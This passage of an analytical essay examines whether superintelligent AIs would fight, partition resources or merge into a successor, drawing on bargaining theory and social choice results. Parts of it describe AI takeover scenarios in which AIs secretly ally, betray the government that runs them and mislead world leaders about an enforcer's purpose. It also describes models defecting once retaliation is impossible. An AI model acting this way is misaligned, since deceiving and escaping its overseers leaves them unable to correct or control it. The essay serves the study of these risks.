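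The scenario gives two reasons why Elara-3, the stronger side, accepts a quarter of the resources. A war would kill a great many people, which matters to Elara-3 but not to its opponents. Elara-3 is also as risk-averse as the humans it represents, and would rather have a smaller part of the universe for certain than risk losing everything. If it valued every part of space equally, it would refuse, because with a 90% chance of winning a war that destroyed 20% of the resources, it could expect 72% by fighting.

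Risk aversion alone explains the deal only if it is extreme. If war gives Elara-3 a 10% chance of losing everything and does no other damage, it should accept the deal only if it values Earth and a quarter of space at least 90% as much as Earth and all of space. That could be true, since a quarter of space is far more than humanity has ever used. If Elara-3 also considers the deaths in a war as bad as losing 30% of the value of Earth and all of space, the deal only needs to be worth 60% as much.

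Agent-4 and Deep-2 are much closer to neutral about risk, and expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing. They estimate that war would be worth at most a tenth of the universe to them, so they should have been willing to accept far less than three-quarters. They get so much because Elara-3 has more to fear from a war.

### From mutual dependence to an enforcer

Agent-4 and Deep-2 had nobody to enforce their alliance when they formed it in October. Each would have liked to cooperate while that was useful and then seize power alone. But Agent-4 needed the Chinese company's computers, and Deep-2 needed Agent-4's better algorithms. Hundreds of thousands of their copies worked together throughout the company, and neither AI could hope to beat the United States without the other. If they had a 10% chance of taking over together and a 1% chance alone, an equal partnership gave each an expected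 5% of the universe, compared with 1% for betrayal.

In December, nothing similar ties Elara-3 to the other two. It doesn't need their help, and it might soon become powerful enough to destroy them. It's less likely, but they might develop a weapon that could defeat it. A promise that suited both sides in December might not suit the stronger side a few months later.

They therefore begin by making it hard for either side to gain strength. Governments shut down most of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new AI. Intelligence agencies search for hidden data centers and biological weapons. These measures seriously damage the economy, and the AIs don't expect them to last. The measures are meant to allow time to build the enforcer, Consensus-1.

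Unlike the Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, this one enforces a treaty rather than pursuing a blend of its makers' goals. The scenario's main author compares it to a government that people obey because it stops their neighbors from robbing them.

But the enforcer has to be stronger than any of the parties, and once it is, they can't correct a mistake in its goals. Like the builders of a merged successor, they have to make a powerful new AI do what they intended. Gatlen estimated a 7.4% chance that Agent-4 in *AI 2027* could align its own successor well enough within a month. The three AIs in the newer scenario have only a few months before they deploy Consensus-1, and they also have to satisfy one another.

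The treaty also protects only those whose interests its designers chose to include. World leaders accept Consensus-1 because they think its purpose is much narrower than it is. In later decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government, which learns too late that Deep-2 and Agent-4 have betrayed it. Hanson, by contrast, hoped that AIs would live under the same law as everyone else.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found its rapid upheaval followed by a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although similar things happen quite often in the group's role-playing exercises. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have broken out. The main author thinks the deal could plausibly fail, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would try to take over. He wrote it as holding largely because that was easier to model.

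He also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. He doesn't know whether those problems reflect something real about such deals or only his own lack of imagination, since he took the idea of an enforcer from *AI 2027*. In the story, the temporary checks on computing power work only because people had invested in the technology beforehand.

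## The case that superintelligences could still fight

A merger or a partition would give P and S more than war, but they still have to reach the deal and keep it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argued in 2022 that an AI could be capable of waging a war but not of avoiding one. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of the same series, calls a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. It then lists the ways agents that maximize expected utility could end up in such a conflict.

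### What could prevent a deal

Private information is anything about an AI's strength or willingness to fight that its rival doesn't know. If the AI might be weak, the rival may do best on average by demanding a lot and accepting some risk of war. The AI could remove the doubt by proving its strength, so private information leads to war only if the AI can't prove it or would be worse off for doing so.

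The AIs may also be unable to commit to peace. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Similarly, P and S could both prefer peace and still fight because neither can bind itself to keep it. For instance, S might attack first because it expects P to grow much stronger.

Some prizes are indivisible, such as a holy site that two countries claim. The countries could draw lots, but that works only if the loser gives up the site. Fearon found indivisibility a less compelling explanation of war than the other two, because most disputes cover several matters and one side can usually compensate the other. Before the Franco-Prussian War, the two candidates for the Spanish throne could in principle have taken turns, though convention made that unworkable. If P and S could bind the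 loser of a lottery to accept the result, they would have no reason to fight over an indivisible prize, so indivisibility is nearly a special case of the inability to commit.

Finally, the AIs may fail to coordinate. Even if several enforceable deals exist, each AI has to choose its demand without knowing the other's. If both hold out for more than half because each expects the other to give way, they can end up in a war neither wanted.

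Fearon left this last cause out because he assumed that parties with a good deal available would find it. He thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem. But he was discussing a case where both sides want the same outcome, and talking helps less when each prefers a different deal.

### Is the list complete?

Clifton argues informally that it is, apart from a few implausible cases. For the case where P and S know everything relevant about each other, he cites a 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues about players who can draw lots together and make promises that depend on each other's promises. Such players can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, and they can do so in equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by changing its strategy alone. So if every equilibrium of a game is wasteful,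 the players must be unable to commit or to draw lots. If P and S don't know everything relevant about each other, the only further obstacle is undisclosed private information.

In the remaining cases, a peaceful equilibrium exists but the AIs don't reach it. They could settle on a worse one, like two hunters who each chase a hare because neither trusts the other to help catch a stag. They could also guess wrong about each other and not reach any equilibrium. Clifton adds that an AI might refuse to cooperate because it fears that its rival punishes cooperators. He considers this implausible but can't rule it out.

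The political science lecture *The Causes of War* describes another mechanism, the costs of peace. Suppose P and S can't trust each other to disarm, and guarding their borders would use up 25% of the stock. A 60–40 split would then be worth only 0.45 to P and 0.30 to S, less than the 0.48 and 0.32 they expect from war. Both would prefer an unarmed peace, worth 0.60 and 0.40, but neither can credibly promise to keep it. Clifton's definitions count this as an inability to commit, so his list already covers it, though anyone using the list could easily overlook the case.

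### War before transparency

Clifton accepts that AIs may be much better than humans at proving things to each other. They could let rivals inspect copies of themselves, or build a successor to carry out a treaty. But he doubts whether they could do this before they could start a war.

Early AIs might be able to launch a destructive conflict but unable to design a successor, examine a rival's inner workings, or foresee how their own reasoning could lead to a fight. They would then be little better than humans at solving the problems that cause human wars. Capabilities arrive in roughly this order in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, where two of the AIs can threaten the world with viruses months before anyone can build an enforcer.

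Even AIs that could build transparent successors might not risk it if the work was slow and their rivals could use the time to get ahead. Suppose P again has 60 units of hardware to S's 40, and each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to its hardware. If P puts 20 units into building a more transparent version of itself, S's chance of winning rises from 40% to 50%. War is then worth 0.40 to S, as much as its share of a 60–40 deal, and if P diverts any more, S does better by attacking. The odds wouldn't change if both diverted a third of their hardware, but two AIs that can't see inside each other may have no way to check that the other is doing so.

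Partial progress could even make things worse. An AI whose promises have become more believable can also make more believable threats, and may make them more often. Clifton says internal modeling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group that published his post, supports this.

The argument about timing mostly concerns AIs that have not yet become superintelligent, and it depends on a guess about the order in which they will gain these abilities. But if the guess is right, an early war could determine which superintelligences later exist and can bargain.

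### Too complicated to disclose

More advanced AIs might still be limited in what they can learn about each other, however much time they have. Clifton imagines two complex AI civilizations meeting in the far future. Each one's willingness to fight could depend on so many things that nobody could summarize it, and the other side could learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations. The other side might also be unable to tell whether the information it had received was real.

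He gives this limit a lot of weight because of a result about conditional disclosure, in which one side reveals a secret only after the other is bound not to exploit it. Agents that can disclose conditionally and commit to a deal always have an efficient equilibrium available, so if they fail to disclose what matters, it must be because they are unable to.

P wouldn't need to know exactly how willing S is to fight. If P offers S 42% of the stock, in the middle of the bargaining range, S will accept even if war is worth up to 0.10 more to S than P thought. When war destroys only 1% of the stock, this margin for error falls to 0.005. A simulation is also worth running if it uses less of the stock than a war would destroy. So limits on computation are most dangerous when war would destroy little of the stock, or when the AIs can't verify what they are simulating.

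Fearon noted that two countries' analysts can have the same facts and still disagree about who would win, because war is complicated. He attributed this to limited reasoning and left it out of his strictly rational causes of war. A superintelligence would reason much better, but it would also have to predict a much more complicated rival.

### Spite, unforgivingness and appetite for risk

The causes so far apply to AIs that would be worse off if they fought. Clifton also considers AIs whose goals would make them mind war less, or not at all.

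In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define a spiteful agent as one that wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself, at least under some conditions. It might want to harm everyone, only those it thinks have wronged it, or only members of a certain group. A war that destroys resources on both sides is less of a loss to such an agent, and a victory is worth more to it because its rival ends up with less.

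The arithmetic is the same for a spiteful AI as for one that dislikes its rival's product. If P only disliked staples, S might agree to make something else, but that won't help if P is spiteful toward S, because P will object to anything S wants.

In the table, a spite of 1 means that an AI dislikes its rival getting a percent of the stock as much as it likes getting a percent itself. The odds of victory and the losses from war are the usual ones.

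| P's spite | S's spite | P's share in deals that both prefer to war | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48% to 68% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 0 | 54.7% to 68% | 13.3 points |
| 1 | 0 | 58% to 68% | 10 points |
| 2 | 0 | 61.3% to 68% | 6.7 points |
| 1 | 0.5 | 58% to 61.3% | 3.3 points |
| 2 | 0.5 | None | – |

If war destroys a fraction *d* of the stock, and P and S have spite *s* and *t*, the width of the range is

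*d*(1 − *st*) / ((1 + *s*)(1 + *t*)).

The bargaining range closes when the two AIs' levels of spite multiply to 1 or more, so no amount of spite in one AI can close it if the other has none.

A narrow range also leaves less room for error. If P has spite of 1 and S has none, a deal becomes impossible once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.125, instead of 1.25 as before, so half as much overconfidence is enough to cause a war.

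An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival forever than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. If P insists on 60% and S insists on half, they'll fight as if they had committed to incompatible demands, although neither chose to. Clifton thinks agents this unforgiving are unlikely, as are agents so spiteful that they lose nothing by fighting. He worries more about milder versions of both, which make each of the other causes of conflict more dangerous.

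Like spite, an appetite for risk can rule out a deal, even when it is milder than in the earlier example, where utility was the square of an AI's share. If utility is instead the share raised to the power of 1.5, P would accept no less than 56.9% of the stock and S no less than 43.4%. These add up to 100.3%, so no split would satisfy both.

### How training could produce them

Macé and colleagues describe several ways that training could produce a spiteful AI without anyone intending it. If rivals give way to an AI that seems willing to suffer losses in a fight, training can reward spite because it makes the AI's threats believable. An AI that learns from people might copy their vengefulness or mistake their errors for spite. It might also learn a sensible habit of punishing cheats but punish them far too harshly. If its training partners never cheat, it never has to carry out the punishment,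 so training doesn't correct the harshness.

Their simplest example is training that rewards an AI for beating others instead of for doing well. Caspar Oesterheld discusses this in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Suppose a program in a tournament occasionally gets a chance to secretly remove 100 of its opponent's points without gaining or losing any itself. If its reward depends on its own points, it has no reason to do so. If its reward depends on its rank, it should always do so, and even give up a few of its own points for the chance. When there are only two players and reward depends on rank, any loss to one benefits the other.

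Ranking can encourage risk-taking too. If only the top places win prizes, a program may do better with a 10% chance of 100 points, and otherwise none, than with a reliable 90 points that leaves it in the middle. Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups, having each program play only against the other group, and ranking it within its own. A program then gains nothing by harming its opponents, but the organizers learn less because each program faces only about half as many opponents.

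Developers have reasons to use competitive training anyway. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes language models that learned by playing two-player zero-sum games against copies of themselves. This improved their reasoning on other tasks, while training against fixed opponents failed. The result concerns reasoning, so it isn't evidence that such games make a model spiteful.

Macé and colleagues aren't confident that changing the training would help. If an AI's goals form late, or in ways nobody can predict, removing competitive games from training may not affect the goals it ends up with. Making an aligned AI less spiteful could also lead rivals to offer it worse deals. In the table, P's lowest acceptable share rises from 48% to 58% when only P becomes spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not know how spiteful an AI is or may already have committed to a demand.

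### Would a superintelligence trained alone cooperate?

Five researchers, four of them at Google DeepMind, made a broader argument about training in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, June 2026). They use "solipsistic" for training that treats the world as fixed and other agents as things to predict. Once developers release an AI trained this way, people, institutions and other AIs change their behavior in response. The harder the AI exploits a pattern in their past behavior, the faster the pattern disappears. In the paper's opening example, competing AIs make false restaurant bookings, the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get a table even though every system worked as intended.

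The formal result separates what an AI would gain by becoming more exploitative if others stayed the same from what it loses when they react. If P would gain 3 points by bargaining harder but S's reaction takes away 5, P ends up 2 points worse off. The proof assumes that others' reactions harm the AI enough to outweigh its gain, so it shows how exploitation can backfire but not how often it does.

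Trivedi and colleagues expect that greater intelligence won't solve this. An AI that models its rival has to model the rival's model of it, and so on, but it must stop somewhere. They also argue that nobody can learn from past data how others will respond to an AI unlike any before it, and that predicting a whole society is too complicated. The last problem is smaller with only two AIs, which might also be able to read each other's code instead of guessing.

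They define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones, and this process can include competition. An AI could be uncooperative in this sense without starting a war. Much of their case also depends on people accepting an AI's decisions as legitimate, which may not matter to P and S.

Tests of language models partly support them, because cooperation doesn't reliably increase with capability. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games. The models had similar strategic skill, but their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). The developer mattered more than the model's size or reasoning ability. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models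 and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason cooperated less when deciding how much to contribute to a common good.

But ordinary training has produced some very cooperative models, and Affonso found that larger models tended to cooperate more than smaller ones of the same generation. This counts against Trivedi and colleagues' claim that more capable systems exploit others more. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three reasoning models cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones, so they weren't simply selfish.

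All these models are far from superintelligent, and small details can change how they play. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes larger models that almost always cooperated when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but played erratically when they were called "Circle" and "Square". Affonso used neutral names, which makes his results more reliable. He also found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds but never in the last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. An AI like that would be a poor partner in a treaty whose final step left it free to cheat.

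Trivedi and colleagues want developers to train and test AIs alongside other AIs that adapt to them. This may not require a new kind of training. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents with a varied set of partners, using standard reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. The agents learned to work out each partner's strategy during play, and they came to cooperate. If this still works at larger scales, developers can fix the problem of isolated training.

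### Is an agent that ends up in a costly war rational?

Optimists reply that if an agent predictably ends up in destructive wars, it could do better by changing how it makes decisions, so it isn't fully rational. Slepnev's "sufficiently rational" agents, for example, could bind themselves in advance.

The reply uses a stronger idea of rationality than Clifton's. Clifton's requires only that an agent maximize expected utility given its beliefs. Suppose P can have 60% of the stock for certain, or demand 66% with a 90% chance that S will accept and a 10% chance of war, which is worth 48% of the stock to P. The demand is worth 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.642 to P, so P should make it. If war comes, both AIs will wish they had settled, but P would make the same choice with the same information. Avoiding such wars requires both sides to change something, for example by adopting a reliable way for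 S to show its strength.

Clifton accepts that agents following some theories of rational choice would avoid conflict more often. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, so it cooperates with a near copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but P and S may not be similar enough for this reasoning to apply.

The reply also assumes that the AIs can change themselves before a war starts and prove to each other that they have. And it assumes that war is a loss by their own standards, but a sufficiently spiteful AI could choose war without making a mistake.

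It could remove its own spite. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an advanced AI might rewrite its goals to become better at cooperating and making promises, but also to become better at making threats. If P visibly gave itself spite of 1, S would have to offer it at least 58% of the stock instead of 48%. If S did the same at the same time, there would be no split that both preferred to war.

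## Whether one set of goals can represent both parties

Before P and S can build a successor, they have to decide what goals to give it. Dai first proposed a weighted average of their two utility functions. For example, P's might get a weight of 0.6 and S's 0.4, however the two settle on those numbers. A famous theorem seems to recommend such an average.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, was asking how a society should weigh its members' interests. For P and S, his assumptions are:

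- P and S each have preferences that fit expected utility theory.
- The successor's preferences fit it too.
- If P and S both consider one gamble at least as good as another, so does the successor. If one of them also considers it better, the successor considers it better.

The last assumption is called ex-ante Pareto because it concerns gambles before anyone knows their outcomes. If all three assumptions hold, the successor must maximize a weighted sum of P's and S's utilities.

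Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this with two people and some fruit, and the same argument works for P and S. Put each AI's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the successor's utility be 0 when both AIs get 0. Now take an outcome X that is worth 0.7 to P and 0.5 to S, and compare two gambles on a fair coin:

- Heads gives X, and tails gives both AIs 0.
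- Heads gives P 0.7 and S nothing, and tails gives S 0.5 and P nothing.

Both gambles give P a 50% chance of a utility of 0.7 and S a 50% chance of a utility of 0.5. P and S are each indifferent between the gambles, so the successor must be too. Its utility for X must therefore equal the sum of its utilities for the two one-sided outcomes. P is also indifferent between a certain 0.7 and a 70% chance of 1, so the successor's utility for P's one-sided outcome must be 0.7 times some fixed number. By the same reasoning, its utility for S's one-sided outcome must be 0.5 times another fixed number. The successor's utility for X is then 0.7 times the first number plus 0.5 times the second, and these numbers are the weights it gives to P's and S's utilities.

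Philosophers dispute whether utilities of this kind measure well-being, and so whether the theorem supports utilitarianism. P and S can ignore that dispute, since they only want a successor that acts on their preferences. But the theorem works only if they agree on the probabilities, an assumption that Harsanyi left unstated and that the AI researcher Andrew Critch pointed out in an interview with Filan (2020).

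### When the larger weight takes everything

Even when P and S agree on every probability, a 60–40 weighting doesn't produce a 60–40 mix. If the successor turns a fraction *x* of the stock into paperclips and the rest into staples, its utility is

0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.4 + 0.2*x*.

This is highest when *x* is 1, so the successor makes only paperclips. S gets nothing, which is worse than the 0.32 it expects from war, so it refuses the merger. Adjusting the weights doesn't help much, because whichever party has the larger weight gets everything. With equal weights, every split is worth 0.5 to the successor, so it has no reason to prefer one. P and S could tell it to break ties at 60–40, but the tie would disappear if a paperclip took 1% less metal than a staple.

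They could instead order the successor to make a 60–40 mix, as in Alexander's version of the merger. Harsanyi's theorem implies that such a successor will sometimes turn down a gamble that both of them want. Suppose running two kinds of factory uses up a tenth of the stock, while running one kind uses up none. The mix is then worth 0.54 to P and 0.36 to S. Both would prefer a lottery with a 60% chance of all paperclips and a 40% chance of all staples, which is worth 0.60 to P and 0.40 to S. The successor would reject the lottery because neither outcome is the mix it was ordered to make.

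Weighted sums work better if each additional percent of the metal matters less to an AI than the last. The successor then shifts metal toward paperclips only until the next bit would add the same weighted utility as paperclips or staples. If each AI's utility is the logarithm of its share, and *x* is the share made into paperclips, the next bit is worth 1/*x* to P and 1/(1 − *x*) to S. The successor stops where 0.6/*x* = 0.4/(1 − *x*), so *x* = 0.6. With square roots instead of logarithms, the ratio of the shares is the square of the ratio of the weights, or 1.5² = 2.25, which gives a split of about 69–31.

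| Each AI's utility from a share *x* | P's share under 60–40 weights | S's share |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 100% | 0% |
| *x* to the power of 0.9 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Square root of *x* | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| Logarithm of *x* | 60% | 40% |

A slight curve in the utility function isn't enough, as the second row shows. P and S can also correct for the curve when they set the weights. If both have square-root goals, weights of about 0.55 and 0.45 produce a 60–40 split.

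Differences between resources can also let one set of goals represent both parties when their goals are linear. In the earlier example with two kinds of ore, a successor with 60–40 weights would use each kind for the product it suits, and both AIs would get 0.75. But it would do the same with any weight for P between 0.25 and 0.75, so within that range P would gain nothing from its greater strength. If deposits varied gradually instead of coming in two kinds, a small change in the weights would change the use of only a few deposits, and P and S could fine-tune the result.

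### An object that serves both goals

Merging is most attractive when the AIs can make something they both value. Suppose a bent piece of wire takes as much metal as a paperclip or a staple, and P values it at 80% of a paperclip while S values it at 80% of a staple. If the successor fills the universe with these wires, each AI gets 0.8, instead of the 0.60 and 0.40 they'd get from a partition. A successor that maximizes the weighted sum will choose this plan, because the wire is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.8 to it and paperclips only 0.6. It would choose the wire for any weights between 0.2 and 0.8.

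Two separate AIs could agree to make the wire in their own territories, but each would be tempted to cheat:

| | Worth to P | Worth to S |
|---|---|---|
| Both make the wire | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Only P makes its own product | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Only S makes its own product | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Both make their own products | 0.60 | 0.40 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a partition would again need permanent inspections, while a successor has no reason to cheat itself.

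The gain depends on how much the AIs value the compromise object. If each AI valued the wire at only 55% of its own product, a universe of wire would give P 0.55, less than the 0.60 it would get from a partition. Both would still do better than under a partition if the successor made 20% paperclips and 80% wire, which would be worth 0.64 to P and 0.44 to S. But a successor that weighted their goals 60–40 would make only paperclips.

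### Goals that need most of the universe

Two months after proposing that AIs merge, Dai found a case in which his proposal failed. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same goal for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each.

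Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities. If the successor had a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip target or a 94% chance of reaching the staple target, depending on which it pursued, it would always pursue paperclips. The staple AI can predict this, so it refuses to merge. Dai thought each AI should agree only if merging gave it close to a 50% chance of success.

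An agent that maximizes expected utility never considers a coin toss between two outcomes better than both of the outcomes, because the expected utility of the toss lies between theirs. The two AIs need a merged agent that does prefer the toss. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one, and that the standard theory, which was made for individuals, might not suit an AI that represents a group.

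A simple fix is to flip the coin before building the successor. Both AIs hand their power to a process that neither controls. The choice between paperclips and staples is made by a coin flip they both trust, and the process builds a successor that wants only the winning product. This successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. In the example, the flip gives the paperclip AI a 47.5% chance of success and the staple AI a 47% chance.

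The order matters. If the AIs built the weighted successor first and trusted it to flip the coin, the successor would skip the flip, because it would expect a total utility of 0.945 from flipping and 0.95 from making paperclips without flipping. If they flipped the coin before handing over their power, the loser could still fight, which is the problem with Gatlen's lottery.

P and S could also use a biased coin that gives paperclips a 60% chance. If both have linear goals, this lottery is worth as much to them as a 60–40 partition. With Dai's thresholds, though, a lottery might not improve on war. If war destroys 20% of the stock, the winner keeps 80% and still reaches its target, so war is worth 0.6 to P and 0.4 to S, the same as the lottery. If war would destroy more than 40%, even the winner misses its target, and almost any lottery is better for both.

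### Two guesses at a lock

Dai's other example is about beliefs. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and trying a combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is because they started from different assumptions.

If the two AIs stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess, so it tries. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, the successor gives each guess a 45% chance of being right. Trying one is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than the 2 it gets from trying neither, so it tries neither. Both AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

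The successor may not be the one making a mistake. The two guesses can't both be right, so at least one dollar will be wasted. The AIs agree that both guesses should be tried only because each is confident that the other is wrong. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, and some think a group needn't respect it. But P and S have no reason to join a merger that each expects to be worse than staying apart, however unwise their shared preference looks from outside.

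An AI with one set of beliefs and one fixed utility function generally can't represent two AIs that differ in both, even with a cleverer way of averaging. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved an impossibility result for groups that combine their members' beliefs and values separately. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, showed that when members' beliefs and values both differ enough, ex-ante Pareto leads either to a kind of dictatorship, in which one member's views prevail, or to a contradiction, depending on how strictly the condition is stated.

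### Weights that follow the better forecaster

A successor doesn't need a single set of beliefs. Critch (2017, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*) worked out what an efficient successor must do when the parties' beliefs differ. A successor is efficient if no other plan would look better to one party without looking worse to the other, with each judging by its own initial beliefs.

Such a successor keeps both sets of beliefs. At every step it chooses the action that maximizes

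*w*P × *p*P × (what P expects from the action) + *w*S × *p*S × (what S expects from the action).

The *w*s are the weights agreed at the start. Each *p* is the probability that a party's original beliefs gave to everything the successor has since observed, given the actions it took. So P's weight is in effect updated to

*w*P*p*P / (*w*P*p*P + *w*S*p*S).

Suppose P and S start with equal weights, and an event occurs that P had given a 90% probability and S 10%. P's new weight is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and S's is 0.1. If they had disagreed in the same way about a second event and P was right again, the weights would become about 0.99 and 0.01. The successor therefore gives more weight to both the predictions and the goals of the better forecaster.

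Critch proves this with an imaginary coin. Suppose a toss before the world began, weighted by *w*P and *w*S, picked either P or S. The world works as the picked party believes, and only that party's goals count. An efficient successor acts as if it were trying to achieve those goals without knowing which party was picked. As it observes the world, it uses Bayes' rule to update its probability that each party was picked, and those probabilities are the shifting weights. If P and S have the same beliefs, no observation favors either party, so the weights stay fixed and the result is Harsanyi's theorem.

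In *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If they bet on the color, so that the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. An even split gives each only 20.

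A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. It gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two-thirds, gives Bob the whole cake if her weight is below one-third, and otherwise cuts the cake in half. If the weights can shift, Alice's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the cake turns out to be red. She then gets the whole cake because her weight is above two-thirds.

The same rule fixes the merger in Dai's lock example. The successor judges P's guess by P's beliefs and S's guess by S's beliefs, tries both guesses, and uses the contents for whichever AI was right. Each AI expects 2.7 from this, the same as it would expect on its own.

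*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tests the rule on a simulated frozen lake, a grid on which a program walks toward a goal. One party believed the program's moves always worked and wanted it to reach the first goal. The other believed a move failed 20% of the time and wanted it to reach the second. When every move worked, the program first headed for the second goal, then turned around after eight successful moves and went to the first. The second party had given those eight successes a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

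When the ice was slippery, the program slipped on its first move. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and could never recover. An AI that joins such a merger should be very careful about treating any outcome as impossible.

### Would the loser still accept the deal?

Disagreement about probabilities can make a merger more attractive at the outset. With linear goals and fixed 60–40 weights, S expected nothing. Suppose instead that the successor's weights depend on whether an event happens, and that P considers the event 90% likely while S considers it 10% likely. If it happens, P's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.93 and the successor makes only paperclips. If it doesn't, P's weight falls to 0.14 and the successor makes only staples. Each AI expects 0.9 of the stock, so both are eager to merge, even though one of them will get nothing.

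The loser has no reason to be happy with the result. Desai and colleagues simulated what each party would expect as the program moved across the lake. The party that wanted the second goal remained hopeful until the program turned around, then its expectations fell sharply. They note that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell likewise say that such bets could make negotiations more successful only if the parties still uphold the contract after the bets are settled.

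If the handover is complete, the original S has shut down and can no longer object. But if S still has its weapons, it will fight, because war is worth 0.32 to it and the deal is worth nothing. P and S could prevent this by limiting the bet, so that P gets 67% of the stock if the event happens and 49% if it doesn't. Both results lie inside the bargaining range, so neither AI would gain by fighting afterwards. P still expects 0.65 and S expects 0.49, which is better for both than a flat 60–40 split. Each gives up much of what it hoped to win, but the deal now holds even if the loser can still fight.

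Critch told Filan that his theorem is partly a negative result. A party with inaccurate beliefs loses a small bet at every step, and it may have joined only because of those beliefs. He saw a conflict between cooperation and fairness, because plans that settle bets attract more parties at the start but can leave some of them with almost nothing. He wanted the parties to share information before they signed. In his 2017 paper, he suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in return for what another party knows. He also warns that the parties may have reason to misreport their beliefs.

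How much this matters for superintelligences depends on how far they would still disagree after sharing their evidence. Even tiny disagreements can add up. Suppose P gives each of ten thousand independent events a 51% chance, S gives each 49%, and P is right. By the end, S's weight will usually have fallen from 50% to below 1%.

S can limit how much weight it loses by giving P's view some credence from the start. If S gives a 10% chance to P's whole picture of the world, then S's probability for any series of events is at least a tenth of P's. P's weight can then grow no more than tenfold relative to S's, so equal weights could at worst become 0.91 for P and 0.09 for S. A superintelligence that reasons well should be at least this open-minded, so it would be surprising if honest disagreement alone left it with almost no weight.

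### Geometric rationality

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a different way to combine goals, which he calls geometric rationality. Instead of adding the parties' expected utilities, the successor multiplies them. A December 2025 forum post, *unpacking geometric rationality*, rebuilds the idea from small pieces for readers who found Garrabrant's own explanation hard to follow. With 60–40 weights, the successor maximizes

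(P's expected utility)^0.6 × (S's expected utility)^0.4.

If either party expects nothing, the product is zero, so the successor never leaves either party expecting nothing if it can avoid it. For linear goals, the product is highest at a 60–40 split. In Dai's threshold example, the successor prefers a coin toss to making only paperclips, because the toss gives both AIs a chance. The AIs therefore don't need a separate coin flip before the successor is built.

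The price is one of the axioms of expected utility theory. The independence axiom requires that if you prefer one prospect to another, you still prefer it after both are mixed with the same chance of some third prospect. Garrabrant rejects this, and illustrates why with a married couple. She would rather live in Atlanta and he would rather live in Boston, but he may get a job offer in California that he wants much more. The utilities here are invented to fit the story:

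| | Worth to her | Worth to him | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.286 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |

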